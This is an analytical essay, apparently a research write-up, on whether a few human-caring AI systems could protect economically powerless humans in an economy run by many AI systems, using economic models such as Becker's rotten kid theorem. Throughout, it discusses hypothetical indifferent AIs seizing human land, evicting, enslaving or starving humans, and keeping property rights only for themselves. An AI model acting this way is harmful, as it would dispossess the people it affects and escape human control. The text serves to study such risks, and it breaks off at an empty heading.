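# Whether a few human-caring AI systems could protect humans in an economy run by many AI systems

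## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Partial alignment means that some AI systems care about humans and others do not. It matters most in an economy that AI systems run for themselves, where humans own little and nobody needs their work. Human welfare would then depend on what the caring systems could do with their own wealth, and on whether the other systems had selfish reasons to cooperate.

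The simplest version of the question has three parties. A caring AI values human welfare for its own sake and will spend resources on it. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, and helps or harms humans only as a means to its own goals. Humans are dependents, who cannot support or defend themselves and live on what others give or leave them. All three exist in a multipolar machine economy, in which many separate AI systems, none dominant, own and produce most of what there is. An indifferent AI might buy the land that grows humans' food, without any ill will, because the same land suits a solar farm. The question is when the caring AI's concern for humans would give the indifferent AI a selfish reason to leave that land alone.

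### Many AI systems, and humans with little leverage

In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used "AI polytheism" for a future with many AI systems and "AI monotheism" for the older picture, in which one system outruns all the others. Millidge finds polytheism plausible because one system could run away from the rest only if returns to intelligence did not diminish, and most returns in the real world do. Millidge adds that a system more powerful than any single rival could still be far from more powerful than all of them combined.

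Market economics also suggests that there will be many AI systems. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, observe that training the best model in the world is very expensive, while training one just as good six months later is cheap, so they expect followers to keep catching up. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, which leaves room for many cheaper, specialized systems that delegate to and trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a possible end state, a global economy in which AI agents create value without human labour.

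None of this shows that the systems would differ in what they value. Goldstein and Salib write about rival companies, and Tomašev and colleagues note that many agents may be copies of one base model. A million copies of one AI that is indifferent to humans might behave almost like a single party.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that the economy will be run by many AI systems. Their book's story has a single superhuman AI, named Sable, and they defend that choice as realistic in an online supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.02, the reaction explodes, though the two reactions are very similar. If AI systems work like that, a slim lead could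 decide the outcome, and a caring AI that came second would have nothing to bargain with.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of how humans would lose leverage, even without a plot by AI systems. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well at present largely because they need people. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, boycott or choose what to buy. The systems' need for people gives them a more important, implicit influence, which is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it absent. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If AI systems replace workers, people lose their wages and the buying power that comes with them. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits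 then have less reason to heed citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Each loss makes the next easier, because wealth can be used to influence policy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

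Economists disagree about how bad the loss of wages would be. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. A worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This caps total pay while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the economy's eventual capacity at up to 10^54. For ten billion people, those figures imply a share of at most one part in 10^26. Yet total wages in the model stay at or above their old level, because workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before.

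That comforting result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) adds land, which investment cannot multiply as it can capital and labour (now including AI). Suppose, with invented numbers, that land's share of output is 0.1 and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. The wage is then multiplied by 1000^(−0.1), which cuts it by about half. Technology that doubled productivity would make up the loss, and Barnett expects technological progress to outweigh this effect for some time. But innovation has physical limits, and an AI worker may need less energy than a human body, so wages could eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Barnett's guess is a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and two in three within 100. Under the principle of comparative advantage,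 even the less productive party gains from trade, but that gain may be too small to live on.

Low wages alone would not make humans dependents, because people can live on property. Barnett makes this point, and Restrepo assumes that humans own the land and other scarce inputs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, objects that if humans keep their capital and AI systems invest it faithfully, the income goes to the human owners. A few people would then probably become very powerful, unless AI systems are misaligned or come to own property. This is a good objection, because the three-party situation requires both automation and a transfer of wealth to AI systems, whether through property rights, through AI managers that stop serving the owners, or by force. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios,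 identifies another shared assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption.

### Whether AI systems will care, and what follows if some do

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope of partial alignment. They grant, on the supplement's page *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe by building a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones "strike a deal for us". But they think even one in ten is out of reach, because developers grow AI systems by training and do not design their drives, and care of the right kind is too small a target to hit 10 per cent of the time. They also think a thousand systems with a thousand strange goals would be no better than one.

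*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* also disputes that a system which is somewhat nice now will be somewhat generous later. It imagines an AI with a drive a bit like conservationism, which preserves humans but edits them to suit its tastes, much as people might preserve nature but remove the mosquitoes. Another AI grants every human wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. Systems like these would not count as caring AIs in the sense used here, because they value something other than human welfare.

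Millidge is more hopeful, arguing that competition itself produces kindness and fairness because groups that cooperate beat loners, and that language models already understand such values well from human writing. But the first condition Millidge lists for cooperative values to evolve is that the parties have roughly equal power. AI systems might meet that condition among themselves, but humans who own and produce nothing would not. The machines in an AI society could therefore treat each other honourably and fairly and still have no place for humans.

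Whether any AI systems will care about humans is thus still disputed. This report is about what would follow if some did. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about this beyond "perhaps". Their figure of a tenth of the universe makes sense if the caring systems own a tenth of everything, can keep it, and spend it all on humans. But the other systems could take that share, leaving humans with nothing. Or they might find it profitable to treat humans decently, and then a small caring minority would secure far more protection for humans than its own wealth could pay for.

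### Three channels from care to protection

Suppose an economy yields 100 units of income a year, split equally among ten AI systems, and humans receive nothing. One of the AI systems cares about humans, and the other nine are indifferent to them. Humans need 2 units a year to live, and they drink from a river.

The simplest channel is direct support, in which the caring AI spends 2 of its 10 units on humans. *But why would the AI kill us?* cites the precedent of horses, which lost their economic use but are still around because some people enjoy having them. Direct support requires nothing from the indifferent systems, but it also doesn't limit what they do. If their demand for land raises the cost of feeding humans tenfold, the same support would cost 20 units, which is more than the caring AI has.

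A caring AI could also protect humans by making gifts that change what is profitable for indifferent systems. Suppose an indifferent AI upstream would gain 1 unit from a dam that cuts off the river, and replacing the water would cost 3. The caring AI makes yearly gifts to this neighbour as well as to humans. If the dam goes up, the caring AI must buy water, so it has less to give away and cuts its gift to the neighbour from 3 units to 1.5. The neighbour gains 1 unit from the dam but loses 1.5 in gifts, which leaves it half a unit worse off. A selfish owner who foresees this does not build the dam, even though nobody has made a threat or signed a contract. The general form of this idea is the economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem, the claim that selfish members of a group will maximise its total income if an altruist makes gifts to all of them. But Becker's altruist also cares about the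 selfish members, and it is not clear why a caring AI would care about an indifferent one.

Two parties can bargain without caring about each other. Suppose the caring AI pays its neighbour 2 units a year not to dam a river. The neighbour is 1 unit better off than with the dam, and the caring AI is 1 unit better off than if it had to replace the water. Each side needs some assurance that the other will keep to the bargain, and if the caring AI is known to pay, others may threaten to build dams so that it pays them too.

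An indifferent AI might also spare humans for selfish reasons that don't depend on any AI caring about humans, such as an interest in stable property law. This possibility is the baseline for measuring all three channels.

### Preferences, last moves and breakdowns

Economists call preferences selfish when only the agent's own outcome counts in them, and altruistic when someone else's welfare counts as well. The words carry no praise or blame. An AI that wants nothing except to prove theorems is selfish in this sense, however harmless its hobby. In symbols, an indifferent AI with income y simply maximises y. A caring AI might divide its income between its own projects, c, and human consumption, h, so as to maximise

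(1 − θ) ln c + θ ln h,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares. The logarithms mean that each extra unit matters less than the one before. An AI with these preferences spends exactly the fraction θ of its income on humans who have nothing else. With θ = 0.2 and 10 units, humans get 2.

If the same AI's income rises to 15, humans get 3. Human welfare is then a normal good for the AI, something it wants more of when it is richer. An AI might instead care about humans but want them to have only 2 units, in which case they would gain nothing when it got richer. The condition matters for gifts in particular, because the upstream neighbour has a stake in the caring AI's prosperity only if the gift it receives rises and falls with that prosperity. For that to happen, the neighbour's welfare must also be a normal good for the caring AI.

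To predict what selfish agents will do when they act in turn, game theorists start at the last move and work backwards, a method called backward induction. Suppose that in the bargain over the river, the caring AI promises to pay its 2 units at the end of the year, after the neighbour has left the river alone. By then the river has already flowed all year, so a caring AI that values only its own projects and human welfare gains nothing by paying and keeps the money. The neighbour, who moves earlier, foresees this and builds the dam. Both end up worse off than if the neighbour could have relied on the promise: the neighbour gets 1 unit instead of 2, and the caring AI spends 3 instead of 2. A court that enforced the contract would change this outcome, and so might a long run of future years in which the caring AI would lose its next deal if it broke a promise. The method assumes that each party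 knows what the others want and reasons correctly about them, which is a strong assumption about people but perhaps less so about advanced AI systems.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining breaks down. In the river example, the neighbour then builds a dam and gains 1 unit, while the caring AI pays 3 for water. Any price between 1 and 3 for not building the dam therefore suits both. If the dam were worth 2.5 to the neighbour, the price would have to be between 2.5 and 3, and if it were worth 4, no price would suit both. A party can get better terms by making breakdown less harmful to itself or more harmful to the other side. Workers do the latter when they strike, and much of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear will be lost is of this kind. Humans who produce nothing cannot strike, so their interests affect the river bargain only through the price the caring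 AI is willing to pay.

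## Models in which no AI system cares about humans

Even if no AI system cares about humans, humans may be safe as long as harming them is unprofitable. The economist Henry Thompson gives the fullest treatment of this possibility in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). Thompson collects the reasons why strong rulers have sometimes treated weak subjects tolerably, and applies them to an AI far more capable than any human. In this model, the AI is indifferent to humans but wants zinc that they own, perhaps to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

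### Sanctions, flight, taxes and credit

Suppose humans can punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or capping its electricity. The AI moves first, so backward induction starts from the humans' response. They will punish only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. The AI foresees their choice, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it if they wouldn't. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that can evade or undo any punishment.

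Humans might then move away. Thompson imagines several equally strong AI systems, each able to take what it likes in its own territory but nothing from its rivals. The local AI can steal everything, or it can skim, which means taking less so that humans stay. If it steals, humans shift part of their production to a rival's territory for good. Let S be the haul from stealing, T the yearly take from skimming, and s what the AI can still take each year after humans have left. Its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it puts today on a unit that arrives next year. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

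δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, with the invented values S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

Fleeing to a rival AI helps humans only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests in a footnote that it might, because it has little use for zinc, is better at stealing, or is more benevolent. The last possibility adds a caring AI to a model that otherwise has none, and humans would have good reason to flee to it.

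If the rivals collude, or a single AI rules everywhere, humans are trapped. Thompson relies here on what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. A ruler with a lasting claim on everything its subjects produce becomes poorer when they produce less. Such an AI would tax humans but leave them enough to make mining worthwhile. The condition is the same inequality, with T as the yearly tax and s as the poor yield from people who have lost everything and see little point in working. The AI would not dam the river its miners drink from, and it might commit to a fixed tax rate so that humans dared to produce more.

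Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough for this, because a system with backups has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on what else the AI could do with the zinc. If the tax brings in only 2 a year and plundered humans still yield 1 (also invented numbers), δ must be at least 0.89. An AI that could invest its haul at more than 12.5 per cent a year would gain more by stealing, however long it expected to live. The AI's interest is also in human output, which is different from human welfare. Thompson accepts that it might enslave humans, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they paid for themselves, which would leave nothing for people too old or too ill to work.

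An AI might also have no lasting stake. If many AI systems have insecure claims to the same zinc, each may get only one chance to take it. Thompson's answer, which draws on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, is that humans produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc must pay before the humans produce it, so the humans trade on credit. The AI pays if βE ≥ I, where E is its gain from the trade, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is its discount factor for the wait. If E is 5 and I is 4, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who go on living at subsistence.

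Thompson says human welfare falls from each case to the next. The model's payoffs do not fully support this, because humans who sell on credit get the full gains from trade, while humans taxed by an AI get nothing for what they hand over. The main conclusion is that the worst outcome occurs only when humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Whether humans are the cheapest supplier

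That conclusion is too optimistic, because flight, taxation and credit all work by threatening the AI with the loss of future human output. Only sanctions can protect people who produce nothing. If the AI could evict the humans and have machines mine the same land for 8 units a year, s in the first numerical example would rise from 2 to 8. Stealing would then bring 10 in the first year and 8 in every later year, compared with 6 a year from skimming or taxing. Restraint would never be the better choice, whatever the discount factor, and a more patient AI would gain more from eviction.

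Humans can't get credit either, since nobody pays in advance for zinc that machines supply more cheaply. In Thompson's model, the AI would then ignore the humans, because robbing people who have almost nothing is not worth the trouble. But subsistence farmers still use land and water, which may be worth taking.

Thompson thinks that the AI would go on using human miners because of comparative advantage. The AI may be better at mining, but its processing power is worth more in other work, such as designing nanomachines. Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend the same idea at greater length in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

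A lawyer hires someone to do her taxes because she cannot copy herself, but an AI can copy itself or build a simple robot that only mines zinc, so it may not need to hire humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems will still be short of something, probably chips or energy. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring humans to maintain its servers, because humans do not run on chips and the AI can pay them in energy. If it is short of energy, it does better to do the work itself, take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the bottleneck. Even then, making chips takes energy, minerals and land, all of which humans need to live. Given time, an AI can turn these into more chips, so human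 labour keeps its value only while something slows that conversion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that AI systems that don't care about humans would not leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would cost them little. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would cost them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their income. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who could use it. Nor would he pay a stranger $77 for a biscuit if he could buy one for less elsewhere, even if he valued it at more than $77. To pay for their sunlight, humans would have to use it to produce more, by the AI systems' standards, than a machine could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

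The theorem of comparative advantage does not contradict this. As a contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem compares trading with being left alone. It does not rule out that one party might do better by killing the other and taking its goods. It also assumes that both parties continue to exist. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because a horse's work does not always pay for its hay.

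This does not prove that humans will never be the cheapest supplier of anything. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing may prefer humans to do certain tasks, in which case no machine would be a substitute. But counting on that would be risky, and such a preference might support only a small number of performers.

### Property and contracts

Law might restrain AI systems after human work has lost most of its value. Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace than at war. In their version, peace gives each side 3,000 and mutual attack gives each 1,000, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. A treaty would not help, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. But courts can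 enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine. Suppose each such contract earns each side 3. After 1,667 of them, each side has more than 5,000, so continued trade beats even a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. With a discount factor of δ per contract, an endless series of contracts is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a discount of 5 per cent a year, one contract a day would be worth more than 20,000 in total, but one a year would be worth only about 60. Peace in this game also depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib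 and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions.

They concede that the scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer. AI systems might still buy land or minerals from humans, but that trade would end once humans had sold them. The losses from fighting could restrain an AI for longer. If a war with even odds would destroy a fifth of all resources, each side can expect only 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, and would accept any peaceful division that gave it more. Humans facing defeat could also destroy what they owned. But an AI that could win quickly and with almost no losses would have no such reason to hold back.

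Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* makes an argument that still applies when human labour is worthless. It argues that AI systems that own property want secure property rights, and that robbing humans would make everyone's property less secure, because each AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Assadi compares humans to Alaskans. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution or by force. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi agrees with the host that the result would be AI systems doing essentially all the work while humans live off the land and companies they own.

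This would protect humans only as owners, so it would do very little for them in an economy where they own little. The same law would also protect an indifferent AI's claim to farmland it had bought from them for a solar farm. Even humans with land could lose it legally if AI systems controlled the government and set a land tax that people without wages could not pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would respect human property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their online supplement, they argue that AI systems could keep property law for themselves and leave humans out. An AI could take human land without alarming other AI systems, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AI systems might not even need to judge one another by past conduct if they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new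 AI that all of them trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold the real power there.

Assadi acknowledges that AI systems might settle on a rule that protects only the property of AI systems, or only that of very good coordinators. But Assadi argues that AI systems will enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with humans, so the line between AI and human will not be the obvious place to divide owners from non-owners. Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet his property is safe because both are subject to the same legal system. Assadi also doubts that AI systems could reliably work out each other's intentions, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure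 that benefited the conquerors is the colonisation of Tasmania, where two societies with no common institutions met suddenly.

So the dispute depends on what AI systems would infer from an attack on human property. An older AI with savings and outdated skills would have good reason to object if they took it to mean that the useless lose their property, but not if they took it to mean that only humans do. A long period of shared institutions makes the first reading more likely, but I see nothing in Assadi's argument that guarantees it. A rule that protects all AI systems and no humans is also simple enough for many selfish parties to agree on.

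When human output is worth nothing to indifferent AI systems, only sanctions, institutions they share with humans, or someone else's concern for humans can restrain them. A caring AI could supply that concern and might strengthen the sanctions and shared institutions. It could punish neighbours that humans are too weak to punish, and if it held land on behalf of humans, even a property law that covered only AI owners would protect that land.

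## The rotten kid theorem: how one giver can discipline selfish agents

A caring AI that guards human land must notice each offence and be strong enough to respond. The giver in Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem needs neither ability. It only chooses how much money to give each recipient, and selfish recipients still have no incentive to harm one another.

### Becker's claim and its early critics

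*A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker 1974) analyzes families with a "head", a member of any age or sex who cares enough about all the others to give money to each of them. Suppose a selfish son can do something that costs him b and brings his sister c. If c is larger than b, family income rises, and the head shifts enough money from the sister to the son to leave both better off. If c is smaller, both end up worse off. The son therefore weighs his sister's income as heavily as his own, though he cares nothing for her. Becker calls this result the rotten kid theorem, and writes that a head "economizes on the amount of true love required in a family".

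The theorem does not depend on kinship. Becker applies the same reasoning to a "synthetic family" made up of a charitable person and everyone who receives that person's charity. He also contrasts his theorem with the Coase theorem, under which family members could reach the same result through bargains and side payments if bargaining cost nothing. In Becker's theorem, the head of the family makes the side payments without any bargaining.

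In 1976 Becker extended the argument to groups of unrelated people. *Rotten kids and altruism* (Collins 2011) retells his example of an egoist who could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The egoist holds back because the altruist would then have less to give, and the egoist would lose more than $800 in gifts. *Altruists and the knowledge problem* (Collins 2013) recounts two replies from 1977. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the altruist must act last. Gordon Tullock doubted that altruists know enough about the people they help, and argued that the result holds only for certain sizes of gain, gift and damage. Becker answered that he had in mind kin and close neighbours, not people a thousand miles away, and accepted that the mechanism works only in small groups.

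### The proof

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives a short proof. A giver and n selfish agents each choose an action, and a stands for the whole list of choices. Agent i's income, m_i(a), can depend on what everyone does, so one agent's gain may be another's loss. Total income, m(a), is the sum of all incomes, including the giver's. After seeing these incomes, the giver divides the total in the way it likes best, which leaves agent i with consumption x_i(m(a)). To bring this about, the giver makes agent i a gift of

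x_i(m(a)) − m_i(a).

Agent i has m_i(a) of its own and receives this gift, so its own income cancels out and it consumes x_i(m(a)). This amount depends on everyone's actions only through the total, m(a). If agent i's consumption is a normal good for the giver, x_i rises whenever the total rises. An agent that wants as much as possible for itself will therefore choose the action that makes the total as large as possible. If it steals ten units from a neighbour and nothing goes to waste, the giver gives it ten units less.

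The proof uses all of these assumptions:

- There is one consumption good, and each selfish agent cares only about how much of it it gets. (Agents with other tastes can break the theorem.)
- The giver is better off when anyone consumes more, including each selfish agent.
- Each agent's consumption is a normal good for the giver.
- The giver can and does make a gift to every agent, whatever the agents do. In symbols, x_i(m(a)) > m_i(a) for every agent i and every possible a. This excludes an agent that could strip the giver of its wealth.
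- Gifts cost nothing to make, so every unit that leaves the giver reaches the recipient.
- The giver moves last. (If it has to move first, the argument no longer works.)
- The agents know all this and reason backwards from the giver's choice.
- Each agent has a best action to choose. Bergstrom ensures this with a technical condition on incomes and actions.

The first assumption makes utility transferable, because a unit of the good is worth the same to an agent whatever anyone has done. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed by examples that the theorem is false without transferable utility. The economist Robert Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, credits Becker with putting the family on economists' research agenda, but argues more broadly that Becker's most provocative conclusions rest on extra assumptions that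 lack empirical support.

The result depends largely on the giver's wealth. *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* (Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2000) describes a household head so much richer than the children that the outcome is the one a benevolent dictator would choose. It draws a parallel with the biologist Richard Alexander's 1974 argument that offspring would serve their parents' interests. Alexander later withdrew his genetic argument for this, but still maintained that parents prevail because they are bigger and stronger. By definition, no AI system in a multipolar machine economy dominates the others in this way.

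### A caring AI that gives to everyone

Suppose a caring AI has an income of 100, an indifferent AI has 8, and humans have 12. The caring AI values the consumption of all three equally, with logarithmic utility, so it divides the total of 120 into three shares of 40 by giving 32 to the indifferent AI and 28 to the humans.

Now suppose the indifferent AI can seize everything the humans have, but destroys half of it in the process. Its income would rise from 8 to 14, and the humans' income would fall to nothing. The total would be 114. The caring AI would raise its gift to the humans from 28 to 38 and cut its gift to the indifferent AI from 32 to 24, so that each party ended up with 38. The indifferent AI would gain 6 from the seizure but lose 8 in gifts, so it leaves the humans alone.

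The cut is not a punishment, since the caring AI would have divided what was left in the same way if a flood had destroyed 6 units. Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the giver does not need to know who caused a loss. The caring AI needs to know only the three incomes. Its gifts also insure the humans, who would lose 12 units of income in a seizure but only 2 units of consumption.

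However, the theorem protects only human consumption, and humans could still lose everything they own. Suppose the indifferent AI wasted nothing and could make the humans' land yield 20 instead of 12. The total would rise to 128 and each party's share to about 42.7, so the indifferent AI would take the land. Humans would consume a little more than before, but they would live entirely on gifts and have nothing to fall back on if the caring AI lost its wealth or changed its mind.

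The incentive to leave humans alone can also be weak. In the first seizure, the indifferent AI bears only a third of the waste. If ten parties shared the total equally, the same waste of 6 units would reduce each share by 0.6, and a small benefit other than income could outweigh that loss. Collins is more pessimistic and expects that in a group of ten, the altruist's gift to any one egoist would usually be too small to outweigh the gains from cheating.

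### A caring AI that gives only to humans

If incomes stay the same but the caring AI values only its own consumption and that of humans, it splits their combined 112 units with the humans, 56 each. The indifferent AI gets no gift and lives on its own 8. If the indifferent AI seizes the humans' 12 units, it has 14. The caring AI still has 100 and splits this with the humans, who have nothing left, so each ends up with 50.

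| | Caring AI | Indifferent AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring AI gives to everyone, no seizure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Caring AI gives to everyone, seizure | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Caring AI gives only to humans, no seizure | 56 | 8 | 56 |
| Caring AI gives only to humans, seizure | 50 | 14 | 50 |

The indifferent AI gains 6 and has no selfish reason to hold back. The theorem applies only if the giver also makes gifts to the selfish agents, and an AI that cares about humans might not care about other AI systems at all. So Becker's theorem does not by itself show that a few caring systems would make the others behave.

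However, the caring AI would need only a modest concern for the indifferent AI to prevent the seizure. Suppose the caring AI wants the indifferent AI to have a fraction w of the total, and splits the rest equally between itself and the humans. The indifferent AI ends up with 120w if it doesn't seize the humans' income and at least 14 if it does, so it holds back if w is more than about 0.117. At w = 0.1, it would get a gift of 4, bringing it to 12, so it would do better to seize the income and have 14.

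So the gift to the selfish agent has to be larger than the 6 units it could gain by doing harm, which is one of the conditions Tullock set out in 1977. According to Collins, Tullock also required the damage to be larger than the gift. That is stricter than necessary, because when the caring AI values all three parties equally, the selfish agent doesn't gain from the seizure even though the damage to humans (12) is smaller than the gift (32).

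Gifts to the indifferent AI also leave less for humans. Humans get 40 when the caring AI values everyone equally, but 50, even after the seizure, when it cares only about itself and humans. They would do best if w were just above 0.117, which would prevent the seizure and leave them with almost 53. If w were above one sixth, they would get less than 50. I see no reason why a caring AI's preferences should put w in the narrow range between 0.117 and one sixth. An AI might well care about all minds, including indifferent AI systems. But if it cared equally about humans and a thousand AI systems, only about a thousandth of its gifts would be meant for humans.

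Becker mentions a weaker condition in a footnote, in which one member gives to a second, who gives to a third. The caring AI might support humans who were fond of the indifferent AI and passed some of the money on to it. The indifferent AI would then have a stake in the humans' prosperity, though their gifts would also have to exceed what it could gain by seizure.

### What could replace the gifts

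The proof requires each agent's final income to rise with the total. In Becker's family this happens because the head loves everyone, but a rule could have the same effect.

The closest substitute is a common fund. All parties pay in their whole income, and the fund pays each a fixed share of the total. An indifferent AI that wasted 6 units in a seizure would lose its share of those 6 units.

Economists have studied a similar arrangement in federations. *Pure Public Goods and Income Redistribution in a Federation with Decentralized Leadership* (Caplan, Cornes and Silva, 2000) models regional governments that contribute to a public good before a central government redistributes income between regions. The outcome in this model is generally efficient. *Decentralized Leadership* (Silva, 2016) adds public goods that benefit only one region. Two selfish regions of equal size spend first, and a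 benevolent centre then equalises their private consumption. Each region therefore bears only half the cost of its local goods, so it buys too much of them. Silva's remedy is a second set of transfers, earmarked for local goods, that equalises those goods too.

A fund for AI systems would face the same problem. If three parties shared it equally and an indifferent AI spent 9 units on its own research before paying in, that AI's final income would fall by only 3 units, so it would buy the research even if it valued it at only 4. To prevent this, the fund would have to count such spending as income, and its managers would need to see every member's accounts.

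Shared ownership is another possibility, and agents need not pool everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much of their rewards selfish agents must share for cooperation to be each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In one game with two players, a player can either gain 1 by defecting or give the other player 3 by cooperating. If each keeps a fraction s of its own reward and hands over the rest, cooperating is the better choice when 3(1 − s) > s, that is, when s is below 3/4. With three players, the 3 units are split between the other two. If each player also divides what it hands over equally between the others, the limit falls to 3/5. By the same arithmetic, each of ten players would have to keep less than a quarter of its reward, and each of a hundred less than about 3 per cent.

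The limit need not fall if the right players hold the shares. In another three-player version, each player's cooperation helps only one other player. Only the player being helped has to give the helper a share, and each player can again keep up to 3/4. The lesson for partial alignment is that an indifferent AI needs a stake in the humans it could harm, but it may not need one in the whole economy.

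In the example with 100, 8 and 12, suppose the indifferent AI keeps a fraction s of its own income and owns a fraction q of the income humans have before gifts. A seizure raises what it keeps of its own income by 6s and lowers what it receives from human income by 12q, so it holds back if q is more than s/2. If it and the humans traded equal shares, each would have to hand over more than a third of its income to prevent the seizure.

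But the indifferent AI would not agree to that trade. If each side received a third of the other's income, the AI would have about 9.3 units, but it could have 14 by seizing. The agents that Willis and colleagues describe would sign such contracts because every player in their games prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. An AI that humans cannot harm has no such reason to sign. It would accept a one-way stake that let it keep all its own income and receive slightly more than half of the humans', because it would then have just over 14 units.

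The caring AI could achieve the same result with a subsidy. If it paid the indifferent AI slightly more than half a unit for every unit of income that humans had before gifts, the subsidy would total just over 6. This is worth paying because the caring AI and the humans would end up with almost 53 each instead of 50. An unconditional subsidy would achieve nothing, since the indifferent AI could take the money and still seize the humans' income.

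A subsidy tied to total income would work but could be ruinous. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how hard it is to get selfish players to cooperate by finding the smallest fraction of total welfare that each player must be offered, on top of its usual payoff, to ensure that no player gains by departing alone from the best joint outcome. For some games, including one in which players overuse a common resource, no fraction is large enough. In the example, an indifferent AI offered a fraction α of the total would get 8 + 120α if it left humans alone and 14 + 114α if it did not. To stop the seizure, α would have to be at least 1, so the subsidy to that AI would be at least the economy's entire income.

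All these substitutes also need a way to hold the parties to their word. Becker's family can do without one because its head still wants to give when the time comes. In the river example, a caring AI with no affection for its neighbour could break its promise of a subsidy, and an indifferent AI would prefer to leave a common fund once it had something worth keeping. Besides courts, Willis and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically under agreed conditions. AI systems might also let programs act for them and inspect one another's programs in advance. Systems that trade with each other would want such tools for their own business, and a caring AI could then use them on humans' behalf.

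## Where the theorem fails: poor givers, other tastes and hidden actions

In the example where gifts made seizure unprofitable, the caring AI owned 100 of the economy's 120 units. Suppose the two AI systems swap incomes, so that the caring AI has 8, the indifferent AI has 100 and humans still have 12. The caring AI would still like each party to have 40, but it cannot take anything from the indifferent AI, and humans are already richer than it is, so it makes no gifts. If the indifferent AI now seizes the humans' 12 units and wastes half of them, its income rises to 106, and it loses no gifts because it never received any. The caring AI then splits its 8 units with the humans, whose consumption falls from 12 to 4.

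### Givers have to be rich

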